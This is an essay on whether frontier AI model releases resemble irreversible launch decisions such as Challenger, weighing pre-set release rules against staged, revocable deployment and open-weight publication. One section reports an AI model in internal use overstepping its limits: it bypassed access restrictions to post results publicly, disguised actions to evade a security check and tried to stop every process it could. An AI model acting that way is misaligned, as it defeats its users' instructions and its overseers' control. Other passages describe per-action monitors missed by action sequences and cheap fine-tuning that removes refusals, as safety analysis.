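# Whether frontier AI release decisions resemble one-shot launch decisions

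## What is being compared: a launch decision and a model release

Go fever is the space industry's informal name for an urge to launch on schedule that leads a team to discount warnings it would otherwise heed. The phrase dates from the aftermath of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, and its best-known example is the decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger, which engineers and managers argued over on the evening of 27 January 1986. People now cite Challenger in debates about frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They argue that if people under pressure to launch accept risks they would have rejected earlier, AI developers should commit to release rules before that pressure arrives. The strength of this argument depends on how closely a model release resembles a launch.

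### The eve of the launch

The contractor Morton Thiokol built Challenger's two solid rocket boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments against hot gas. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at the planned launch time on the morning of 28 January. By Thiokol's calculation, the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. On that flight, in January 1985, more soot had blown past a seal than on any other flight.

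The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct the teleconference, which began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers argued that cold would harden the rubber rings and slow them as they moved to seal the joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, could not quantify the danger when others on the call pressed him to. Someone also pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot, which weakened the case that temperature was to blame. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, nonetheless presented a firm conclusion that the shuttle should not launch below 53°F.

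Marshall's managers challenged it. George Hardy, a deputy director there, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected on more procedural grounds. NASA's launch commit criteria, the conditions it set beforehand and checked during a countdown, did not cover joint temperature. Mulloy later explained that his point had been that Thiokol was proposing a new criterion on the eve of launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones, and that NASA might not be able to launch until April with such a limit.

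Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said the company had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line, described its data as inconclusive and recommended launch. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke up a little over a minute later, killing all seven crew members. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections.

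Lund's account of why he changed his mind is probably the most useful part of the record. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that its motor was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not prove it. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. But Mason said that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and both he and Lund recalled a rational discussion of the facts, so management's motives remain somewhat uncertain. The reversed burden of proof is harder to doubt, because Boisjoly and Lund both described it despite ending the night on opposite sides.

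### The argument for fixing rules in advance

A precommitment, or pre-set rule, is a rule fixed in advance that binds a later decision, such as a condition under which a developer will not release a model. The alternative is discretion: deciding case by case at the time, with all the information then available. Written out as premises, the argument from go fever for precommitment is this:

1. Judgment about whether to proceed worsens, predictably, as the moment of decision approaches.
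2. The error that results is grave.
3. Nobody can correct the error afterwards.
4. A rule set earlier, away from the pressure, would do better than judgment at the time.

The conclusion is that developers should set the conditions for release beforehand and keep to them. The dispute is over premise 3. If a developer can correct a bad release, it has an alternative to the pre-set rule that NASA did not have. It can release the model, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. If correction is impossible, whatever the developer learns after release comes too late to help.

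The other premises are also open to question. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post, applies premise 1 to AI companies. It argues that competition between laboratories takes the place of the launch schedule, and that the burden of proof again falls on whoever wants to wait. The post adds that Anthropic releases models despite the safety researchers' concerns recorded in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's capabilities and risks. This is weaker than the parallel requires, because the company may have discounted a concern or may have weighed it and found it small, and a recorded concern does not show which.

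The Challenger case is more mixed on premise 4 than its usual retelling suggests. The Rogers Commission recounts that NASA called off a launch attempt on 27 January because crosswinds at the emergency runway exceeded a fixed limit. That night the weather in the booster recovery area was also outside its limit, but that limit was only advisory, and the program manager chose to proceed. Joint temperature, which was the subject of the argument that night, had no limit at all. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that NASA would not have launched if the launch criteria had contained the 53-degree figure. This favors a pre-set rule, but a formal launch constraint already existed because of earlier damage to the seals. Mulloy had imposed it in 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row without the knowledge of the officials above him. A rule gives little protection against pressure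 if the person under that pressure can waive it on his own authority.

AI developers already have rules of roughly this form. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the developer or a regulator first names a "tripwire" capability, such as the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer then commits to specific protections if a model turns out to have that capability. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required protections. When the Carnegie Endowment published its example, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had relatively detailed frameworks. METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the idea in 2023, later counted twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements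 of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it is unclear whether developers would keep these commitments under pressure. Premise 4 depends on whether they would.

### Four properties of a one-shot decision

A decision is one-shot if a serious failure cannot be undone and leaves no chance to try again. In practice, people use the term for a mix of four properties that can occur separately: a single moment of decision, irreversibility, novelty, and a loss too large to permit another try. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses historical failures to distinguish several of these properties, and his cases are helpful here even if one rejects his conclusions about AI.

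NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years, and its engineers could send it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and contact was lost permanently. The irreversible step was routine maintenance seven years after launch, not a single major decision, and it cut off the radio link the engineers would have used to fix the mistake.

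Mars Observer, another NASA probe, illustrates novelty. It fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit, most likely because fuel and oxidizer vapors had collected in its feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the chemistry and had flown earlier probes, but no ground test had reproduced those eleven months. The loss was expensive and ended the mission, but it did not stop anyone from building another probe. France had spent years fortifying its borders with the Maginot Line, but in 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, and the defeat was too complete for France to apply the lesson in the same war. France had no second chance even though the campaign consisted of many battles and decisions.

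Challenger itself had these properties to different degrees. The decision had an identifiable moment if one counts the teleconference and leaves out the weeks of reviews before it. The novelty was partial, since the Shuttle had flown 24 times but never in such cold. The loss was total for the crew but not for the Shuttle program, which later resumed flights. Only irreversibility applied fully, since according to the Rogers Commission there are "no survivable abort options" while the boosters are firing.

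Up to that point a launch is quite easy to reverse. NASA postponed this flight three times and scrubbed it once. On 27 January a faulty hatch handle halted the countdown, and then wind did. On the 28th a failed fire detector delayed the launch by an hour, and ice on the pad delayed it by another. During a hold nine minutes before launch, the crew and every member of the launch team gave their "go." The main engines lit 6.6 seconds before liftoff and the boosters at zero. A launch therefore also has a series of reversible steps, followed by an abrupt change at a point in the countdown that everyone knows beforehand. With a model release it is less obvious where such a change would come, or whether the developer would notice it at the time.

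### The steps of a frontier release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges AI systems along six levels of access, from systems only the developer can use to systems whose components are all public. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, leaving time between steps to find and fix problems. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four increasingly large versions over nine months. A frontier release today can pass through six steps, two of them inside the company. Developers sometimes skip steps, and many models never reach the last one.

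Training comes first and produces the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model responds. At this stage, the developer can still undo almost anything. It can stop the run, train the model differently or delete the weights. The main exception is theft, because the developer can't delete a stolen copy.

The next step is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model itself, often before anyone outside has access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff observed failures that the company's evaluations had not caught during limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Stopping a model at this step is technically simple because the company controls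 the computers and decides who can use the model. But a pause does not reverse what the model has already done, and a model that works for long periods has more opportunities to take unwanted actions before anyone intervenes.

Outside testers may then examine the model. The developer can end their access at will and can still decide not to release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a governance framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, before release. The evaluation could inform the developer's decision, but CAISI could not block deployment, and the developer could ship if CAISI had not finished by a deadline.

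After testing, a developer may open the model to selected customers. The developer can screen these customers, monitor their use and revoke their accounts. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, which Zhang cites as an example of what can happen when a model crosses a high threshold in a safety framework. Solaiman notes that approved users may still get around access restrictions by sharing their credentials or screens with others. The developer also cannot undo what customers have already learned or built with the model.

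General hosted access lets the public use a model through an app or a programming interface (API) while the model stays on computers that its developer or a contracted provider controls. The developer can still strengthen safeguards, measures that limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and outputs, and monitoring. It can also withdraw a released model or update, temporarily or for good. These powers are the basis for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models and learning from their use how to make the next one safe.

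A developer that hosts its model can still lose control of it. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form, and the weights leaked 12 days later, before their planned publication. Withdrawing a model also ends access without repairing the harm people have already done with it, and "correcting the error" in premise 3 could mean either ending access or repairing the harm. If a fault produces a stream of small harms, ending access may be nearly as good as undoing the error, but it would come too late after a single catastrophic use.

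The last step is to publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run, copy and alter. Users can then fine-tune the model (train it further), including in ways that remove its trained refusals. The developer can no longer filter, monitor or shut down users' copies.

### The views to come

Four views differ over where in this sequence, if anywhere, the comparison with a launch holds. The first is that staged, revocable release is unlike a launch because developers can learn from each system in use and correct it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes a similar position, treating the first human-level AI as one point in a continuous series of systems. The second is that publishing model weights is like a launch, even if releasing a hosted model is not, because no developer can recall the weights. The third is that the decisive step comes before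 release, during training or internal deployment, so rules on public access apply too late. The fourth, held by Yudkowsky, is that a sufficiently capable AI allows only one attempt, however many small, correctable steps lead up to it.

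## The view that staged, revocable release is unlike a launch

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, to arrive in a "discontinuous" moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer that expects such a moment can only practice for it, by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a "continuous" world, in which systems improve steadily and developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It concludes that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

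If AGI arrives all at once, its developers will be roughly where Thiokol's engineers were before the Challenger launch, with one decision to make and no way to correct it afterwards. If it arrives gradually, they can use mistakes with earlier systems to avoid worse ones later. An older OpenAI statement on preparing for AGI recommends deploying less powerful versions first for this reason, to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. On this account, it is more important for developers to avoid one-shot decisions than to get better at making them.

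### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the limits of testing. In a comment to the NTIA, a US agency gathering views on open model weights, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it can learn only so much in a lab because it cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a model. If that is right, a developer will release a model with unknown faults no matter how much it tests beforehand.

Limited use is supposed to expose those faults while few people have access and the developer is watching closely, so that a failure affects few people and someone is likely to notice it. A preview without failures is good evidence against frequent faults but weak evidence against rare, severe ones. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions. A preview of 10,000 sessions has about a 10 percent chance of producing it at all, while a public release of a million sessions would produce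 it about ten times.

Correcting a mistaken release depends on the developer hosting the model. If the developer can restrict or end access, the loss is roughly the harm done before it notices the mistake and acts, plus any harm that persists afterwards. In the Challenger launch, the corresponding loss was the crew and everything else aboard.

A mistaken "no-go" mainly delays a launch, but a developer that mistakenly withholds a model also loses what it would have learned from the model's use. A rigid rule could cause that loss repeatedly, particularly if whoever wrote it chose a threshold before knowing which failures the tests would miss. OpenAI gives a related reason for building revision into its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company wants to avoid "ossifying" as particular safety approaches become obsolete.

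This view contradicts premise 3 of the argument for precommitment, that nobody can correct the error afterwards. It is compatible with premise 1, since developers under commercial pressure may still judge badly. The claim is only that their bad judgments will do less harm than NASA's did.

OpenAI still thinks developers need rules. In its 2024 comment, it pairs iterative deployment with four risk levels, from Low to Critical, and commits not to deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards bring its risk down to Medium. In its older statement, OpenAI calls for public standards on when to pull a model from use and accepts that the balance of benefits and harms could shift far enough to change its plans for continuous deployment. In its strongest form, the view is that developers should learn by releasing models as long as failures remain small and correctable, and keep fixed limits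 for other models. This approach depends on someone recognizing in time when a model's failures would no longer be small and correctable.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's first staged release, of GPT-2, is now part of the dispute. In February 2019 the company announced the model, which could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. It published the 355-million version in May, and later the versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. According to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), minimal evidence of misuse, examples of beneficial use and discussions with outside partners made it confident enough to publish the last two. *On the Opportunities and Risks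 of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the strategy as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI offers GPT-2 as an example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and took part in the discussions about the release, rejected that history. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage said OpenAI released the model incrementally, shared lessons at each step, and based none of this on an assumption that AGI would arrive suddenly. The documents from 2019 support his account. OpenAI defined staged release at the time, in a passage it quotes in its 2024 comment, as the gradual release of a family of models with an evaluation of the effects after each stage, which is very close to the method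 it now recommends.

Brundage worried less about the historical record than about the burden of proof he thought OpenAI was setting up, under which people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act on a concern, and "otherwise, just keep shipping." Lund said the burden of proof was reversed in the same way on the eve of the Challenger launch. The argument that releases are reversible makes this burden look reasonable, because people usually ask for less proof before taking a step they can undo. But the lower standard is justified only to the extent that the developer can undo the release, and GPT-2 is an awkward example of a reversible release.

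OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but it couldn't revoke any stage because it published the weights. If the 355-million-parameter version had turned out to be harmful, the company could have withheld the 774-million-parameter version but couldn't have recalled the smaller one.

OpenAI changed this in 2020 by offering GPT-3, a much more capable model, only through an API. It gave several reasons, two of which it repeated in its 2024 comment. Selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work, and an API would let the company respond more easily to misuse. If it published a model openly and the model turned out to have harmful uses, it could not adjust access. OpenAI also felt that a hosted release that widened over time was "inherently safer" because it was hard to predict what people would do with the model.

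The commercial and safety reasons favored the same choice, so the choice is little evidence of which mattered more. Still, hosting did help OpenAI act against misuse. In the 2024 comment, OpenAI describes working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. If OpenAI had published the weights, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware, where the company couldn't see them. The case supports the claim that developers can cut off misuse of hosted models. It is weaker evidence that the resulting harm stays small, since OpenAI doesn't describe what the groups achieved before it stopped them.

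### Selected partners first

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organizations access to new models before the public. Their reasons differed, and neither case fits the simple pattern of releasing a model and then correcting it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic judged that broad access would help attackers as well as defenders, so it gave the model to organizations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, alongside more than 40 other organizations. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 initial partners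 had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

This stage existed mainly to give defenders a head start and only secondarily to find faults in the model, though Anthropic did plan to learn from it. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to refine new safeguards on a less risky Opus model before applying them to models as capable as Mythos. Using a weaker system to prepare for a stronger one is nearly textbook iterative deployment.

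But Anthropic chose not to open Mythos Preview to everyone, even though it could have closed access at the first sign of misuse. In June it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The company evidently did not trust withdrawal to contain the harm, which is reasonable when a user could find a serious vulnerability in one session and exploit it after losing access.

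Zhang treats Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as an example of a company applying a threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, however, states that the decision did not stem from the requirements of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic acted at its own discretion. Supporters of discretion can count this as a success, but it also means that the company's pre-set rules did not require restraint over the risk that worried it most, much as NASA's launch criteria had no limit for joint temperature.

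In June, at the US government's request, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 series to a small group of trusted partners. Two weeks earlier, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) adds a safety reason. Sol, the strongest model in the series, had not crossed the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in tests, but benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI cited that uncertainty and Sol's greater capabilities as its reasons for a phased release. It wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether they hindered legitimate work.

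OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent. It argued that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process not quite "optimal." According to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July, after CAISI ran additional tests and the administration gave permission. The preview lasted only 13 days, whereas OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Thirteen days may be enough to find safeguards that block too many legitimate requests, but it is probably too short to learn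 much about slow or well-hidden misuse.

The choice of participants also affects what a preview reveals. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because auditors may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their partners themselves, and OpenAI shared the names with the government. Customers who want to keep a valuable tool have little reason to publicize its faults, though they have some reason to report them privately.

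### OpenAI's long-running model

The best evidence for learning from limited use comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, the company reported that limited, monitored internal use of its model for long-running tasks had revealed failures that existing tests had missed.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes got around the restriction. In one case, the user had told it to post its results only in an internal channel, but it bypassed the limits on outside access and posted them publicly. In another, it disguised part of what it was doing to get past a security check. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable even when the full sequence led to a result no user would have approved.

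OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole task and can stop it and alert the user, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. To check the monitor, the company reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account.

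This case illustrates the argument. The tests missed a problem, monitored use exposed it, and the developer could stop the release, repair the model and resume. The model would have passed under a rule that relied only on the original tests. OpenAI also concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior and that developers must be able to pause or roll back a release.

This evidence calls for caution because the account is OpenAI's own and gives no failure rates. The rerun was small, and the model might not have repeated the same actions anyway, so some of the apparent improvement could be chance. One of the "low severity" actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage because it timed out. Conditions were also unusually favorable, since OpenAI was monitoring its own staff on its own computers. Monitoring millions of customers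 would be much harder.

According to a footnote to the account, the pause could not undo what the model had already made public. The model had posted results on a faster way to train a small language model, on a benchmark where participants compete for records. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several participants had already seen the method and used it. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, which another company was evaluating on the same benchmark. The method was useful and harmless, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had published something dangerous. This irreversible disclosure happened during an internal evaluation, when the public had no access to the model.

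### Small steps, large steps and the assumption of continuity

Staging delays full release and may bring little benefit when a new model is only slightly more capable than those already available. Anyone who could misuse the new model could do nearly as much harm with an old one, so early users would uncover few new dangers. The benefit would be even smaller for a developer that tested thoroughly before release, blocked misuse reliably and monitored its users closely.

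This seems right for small improvements, but developers cannot always assume that an improvement is small or that their tests are thorough. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was a larger jump than most of its earlier releases. Anthropic also acknowledged in the system card that oversights, discovered late in the evaluation, had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities. The doubt is better read as a guide to when staging is worthwhile, since staging matters more as capability jumps grow and testing becomes less reliable. A developer can also stage a model's features, for example by initially withholding fine-tuning or the software that lets a model carry out long tasks.

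Large jumps between systems, however, weaken the other half of OpenAI's case, that experience with one system shows how to make the next one safe. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. Staging is most useful when a model is very different from its predecessor, but the developer then has less relevant experience to draw on when deciding how to begin the release. OpenAI's statement does not resolve this tension.

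In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for present models, with proper precautions, and agrees that AGI will not arrive in an instant. But he argues that gradual progress can still include "phase changes," points between models at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. If capabilities grow exponentially and developers respond only to harms they can already observe, they will respond too late. The growth in capability that makes failures more dangerous may also defeat the safeguards, so both could happen at once. Yudkowsky takes the stronger view that there is only one attempt.

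OpenAI partly anticipates this in its statement. It calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, and says some future model may be too risky to release widely. It might then restrict the model to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. The statement doesn't explain how OpenAI would recognize such a model beforehand. Mowshowitz approves of iterative deployment only if developers also use it to work out when they should stop. A long run of harmless releases doesn't meet that condition by itself, because a developer would see the same run whether or not a phase change was coming next.

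He applies this view to GPT-2. The fears about the model look silly in hindsight, but nobody knew that in 2019, and he thinks OpenAI was right to test whether they were justified while it could still turn the model off. This slightly overstates OpenAI's control, because it could hold back only the versions it had not yet published. He argues more convincingly that a harmless outcome does not make the earlier caution a mistake.

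Mowshowitz also points to effects of release that have little to do with how the model behaves. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mostly as a "starting gun" that set off a rush of interest in language models and spending on them. OpenAI could not have reversed that rush by shutting ChatGPT down a month later. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it, but has much less control over how competitors and investors respond to the release.

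Even so, he does not reject the view for hosted models. He thinks developers can responsibly be far more aggressive with closed iterative deployment than with open iterative deployment, because they have much better options if something goes wrong. He does not tolerate deployments that nobody can undo, and he counts among these any deployment of a model powerful enough to prevent its developer from undoing it.

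## The view that publishing model weights is a launch

The case for staged release depends on the developer's power to change course, and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that power. It can delete its own upload but not the copies other people have made. People who see publishing weights as a launch conclude that a developer must learn whatever it needs to know about the model before publishing them.

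A developer can cancel the release of model weights only until the file goes online, just as Challenger's launch could be stopped only until its boosters ignited. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. This view is not limited to critics of openness, since Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework, publishes open models itself.

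An irreversible release is not necessarily dangerous. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing its weights, but it found minimal evidence of misuse. The comparison with Challenger holds only if the error is grave as well as permanent, and most of the disagreement about open weights is over how grave it could be.

### What a developer loses with each copy

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers a developer loses over each downloaded copy, including monitoring use, limiting requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards and revoking access. The developer may still host the same model and monitor its own customers, but anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can use a copy instead.

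Developers' inability to update released copies affects careful users as well as malicious ones. A host can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but a fix to an open model helps only if the people running copies install it, and someone who benefits from the flaw has no reason to do so. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few open models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them.

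Trained refusals stay with the downloaded model, but they are easy to remove. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is learned in training and stored in the same parameters as the model's knowledge, so anyone with the parameters can train the model further until it stops refusing, usually without losing much of that knowledge. Toh and Jain cite one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. These figures are for older models, and the cost for a much larger one would be higher. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, even when the new training data is harmless. Filters on requests and outputs protect even less, because they are separate from the model and a user can run it without them.

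A safety test of the published model therefore provides little evidence about the altered versions people will make from it. Someone can also remove a hosted model's refusals if the developer offers fine-tuning through its API, but the developer can detect the attempt and revoke access. Once someone posts an altered open model online, others can use it without repeating the work.

### Stable Diffusion and WizardLM-2

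Developers have lost control of weights through ordinary events. In Solaiman's account of the Stable Diffusion release in August 2022, the weights leaked 12 days into a hosted first stage. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, however, the first stage gave approved researchers the weights themselves, while more than 10,000 people were testing a beta version. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on 18 August that just over a thousand researchers had received access the week before.

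Users of the message board 4chan reportedly obtained the model and made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates this to 17 August, which is less than 12 days after the researchers received access, so the 12-day figure is probably imprecise or counts from an earlier step. The file was already on computers outside the company's control when it leaked, so the case is weak evidence that hosted models leak. It is better evidence that a developer can't rely on approved downloaders to keep a file private. Solaiman makes the same point about gated downloads in general, since researchers tend to share things within their own circles.

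Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters (2022). The leak probably made little difference to who eventually had the model, because Stability AI published it on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). But after the leak, the company could no longer change its mind about releasing the model. The public version came with a filter for undesirable images, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said users could readily adjust the filter's settings.

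In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it elsewhere. 404 Media concluded in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that nobody could now remove it from the internet. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had already put it online as an experimental offering.

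Microsoft already required approval from a Deployment Safety Board before anyone published a model, according to reporting by The Information relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The team's account describes a forgotten step and shows no sign of go fever. The case still bears on the argument for precommitment, because a rule that people have to remember gives little protection when a single upload can break it. A technical block on uploads without the board's approval would have given more protection. The known consequences were mild, and toxicity tests look for offensive output rather than help with weapons, but Microsoft would have been just as unable to recall a dangerous model.

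### OpenAI attacks its own model

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests, and that weights can't be pulled back once released. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in August, along with a study of the worst an attacker might do with it.

Developers had usually assessed open models by how often they refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. They therefore trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain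 the model extensively but not build an equivalent from scratch.

They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

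Further training reduced refusals to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. In biology, the researchers also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model exceeded the expert score of about 20 percent. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

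The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers used 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but any improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent on the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

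Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Someone who sees publication as a launch would ask for this kind of study. OpenAI tried to observe misuse before release because it could not correct misuse afterwards.

The conclusion is less certain than the amount of testing suggests. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. They may also have understated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Most of the tests measured performance on harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack, and some had wide margins of error. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result.

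NASA's engineers had to judge one flight, in conditions they could forecast a day ahead, but a developer who publishes model weights has to judge everything people will do with them for as long as copies exist. Even a perfect test in August 2025 could not have covered training methods and tools invented later.

### Can a developer build in protections that last?

One way to make a model hard to alter for harmful purposes is to remove dangerous material from its training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. OpenAI filtered hazardous documents out of the data for gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the second measure, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. They found no substantial difference in biology, so the remaining data was evidently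 enough for gpt-oss to learn from.

More thorough filtering seems to do better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as the protections added after initial training that they tested for comparison. That is also far more training than the hundred or so examples that can remove a model's refusals, but it would still be a small job for an attacker with the budget that OpenAI assumed.

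The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, such as through a search tool. This gap is serious because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their altered model's gains in biology to removing refusals and web browsing. Filtering may therefore work best against dangers that require knowledge a person can't easily look up. It is also poorly suited to cybersecurity, because a model that can write and repair software already has much of the skill needed to attack software.

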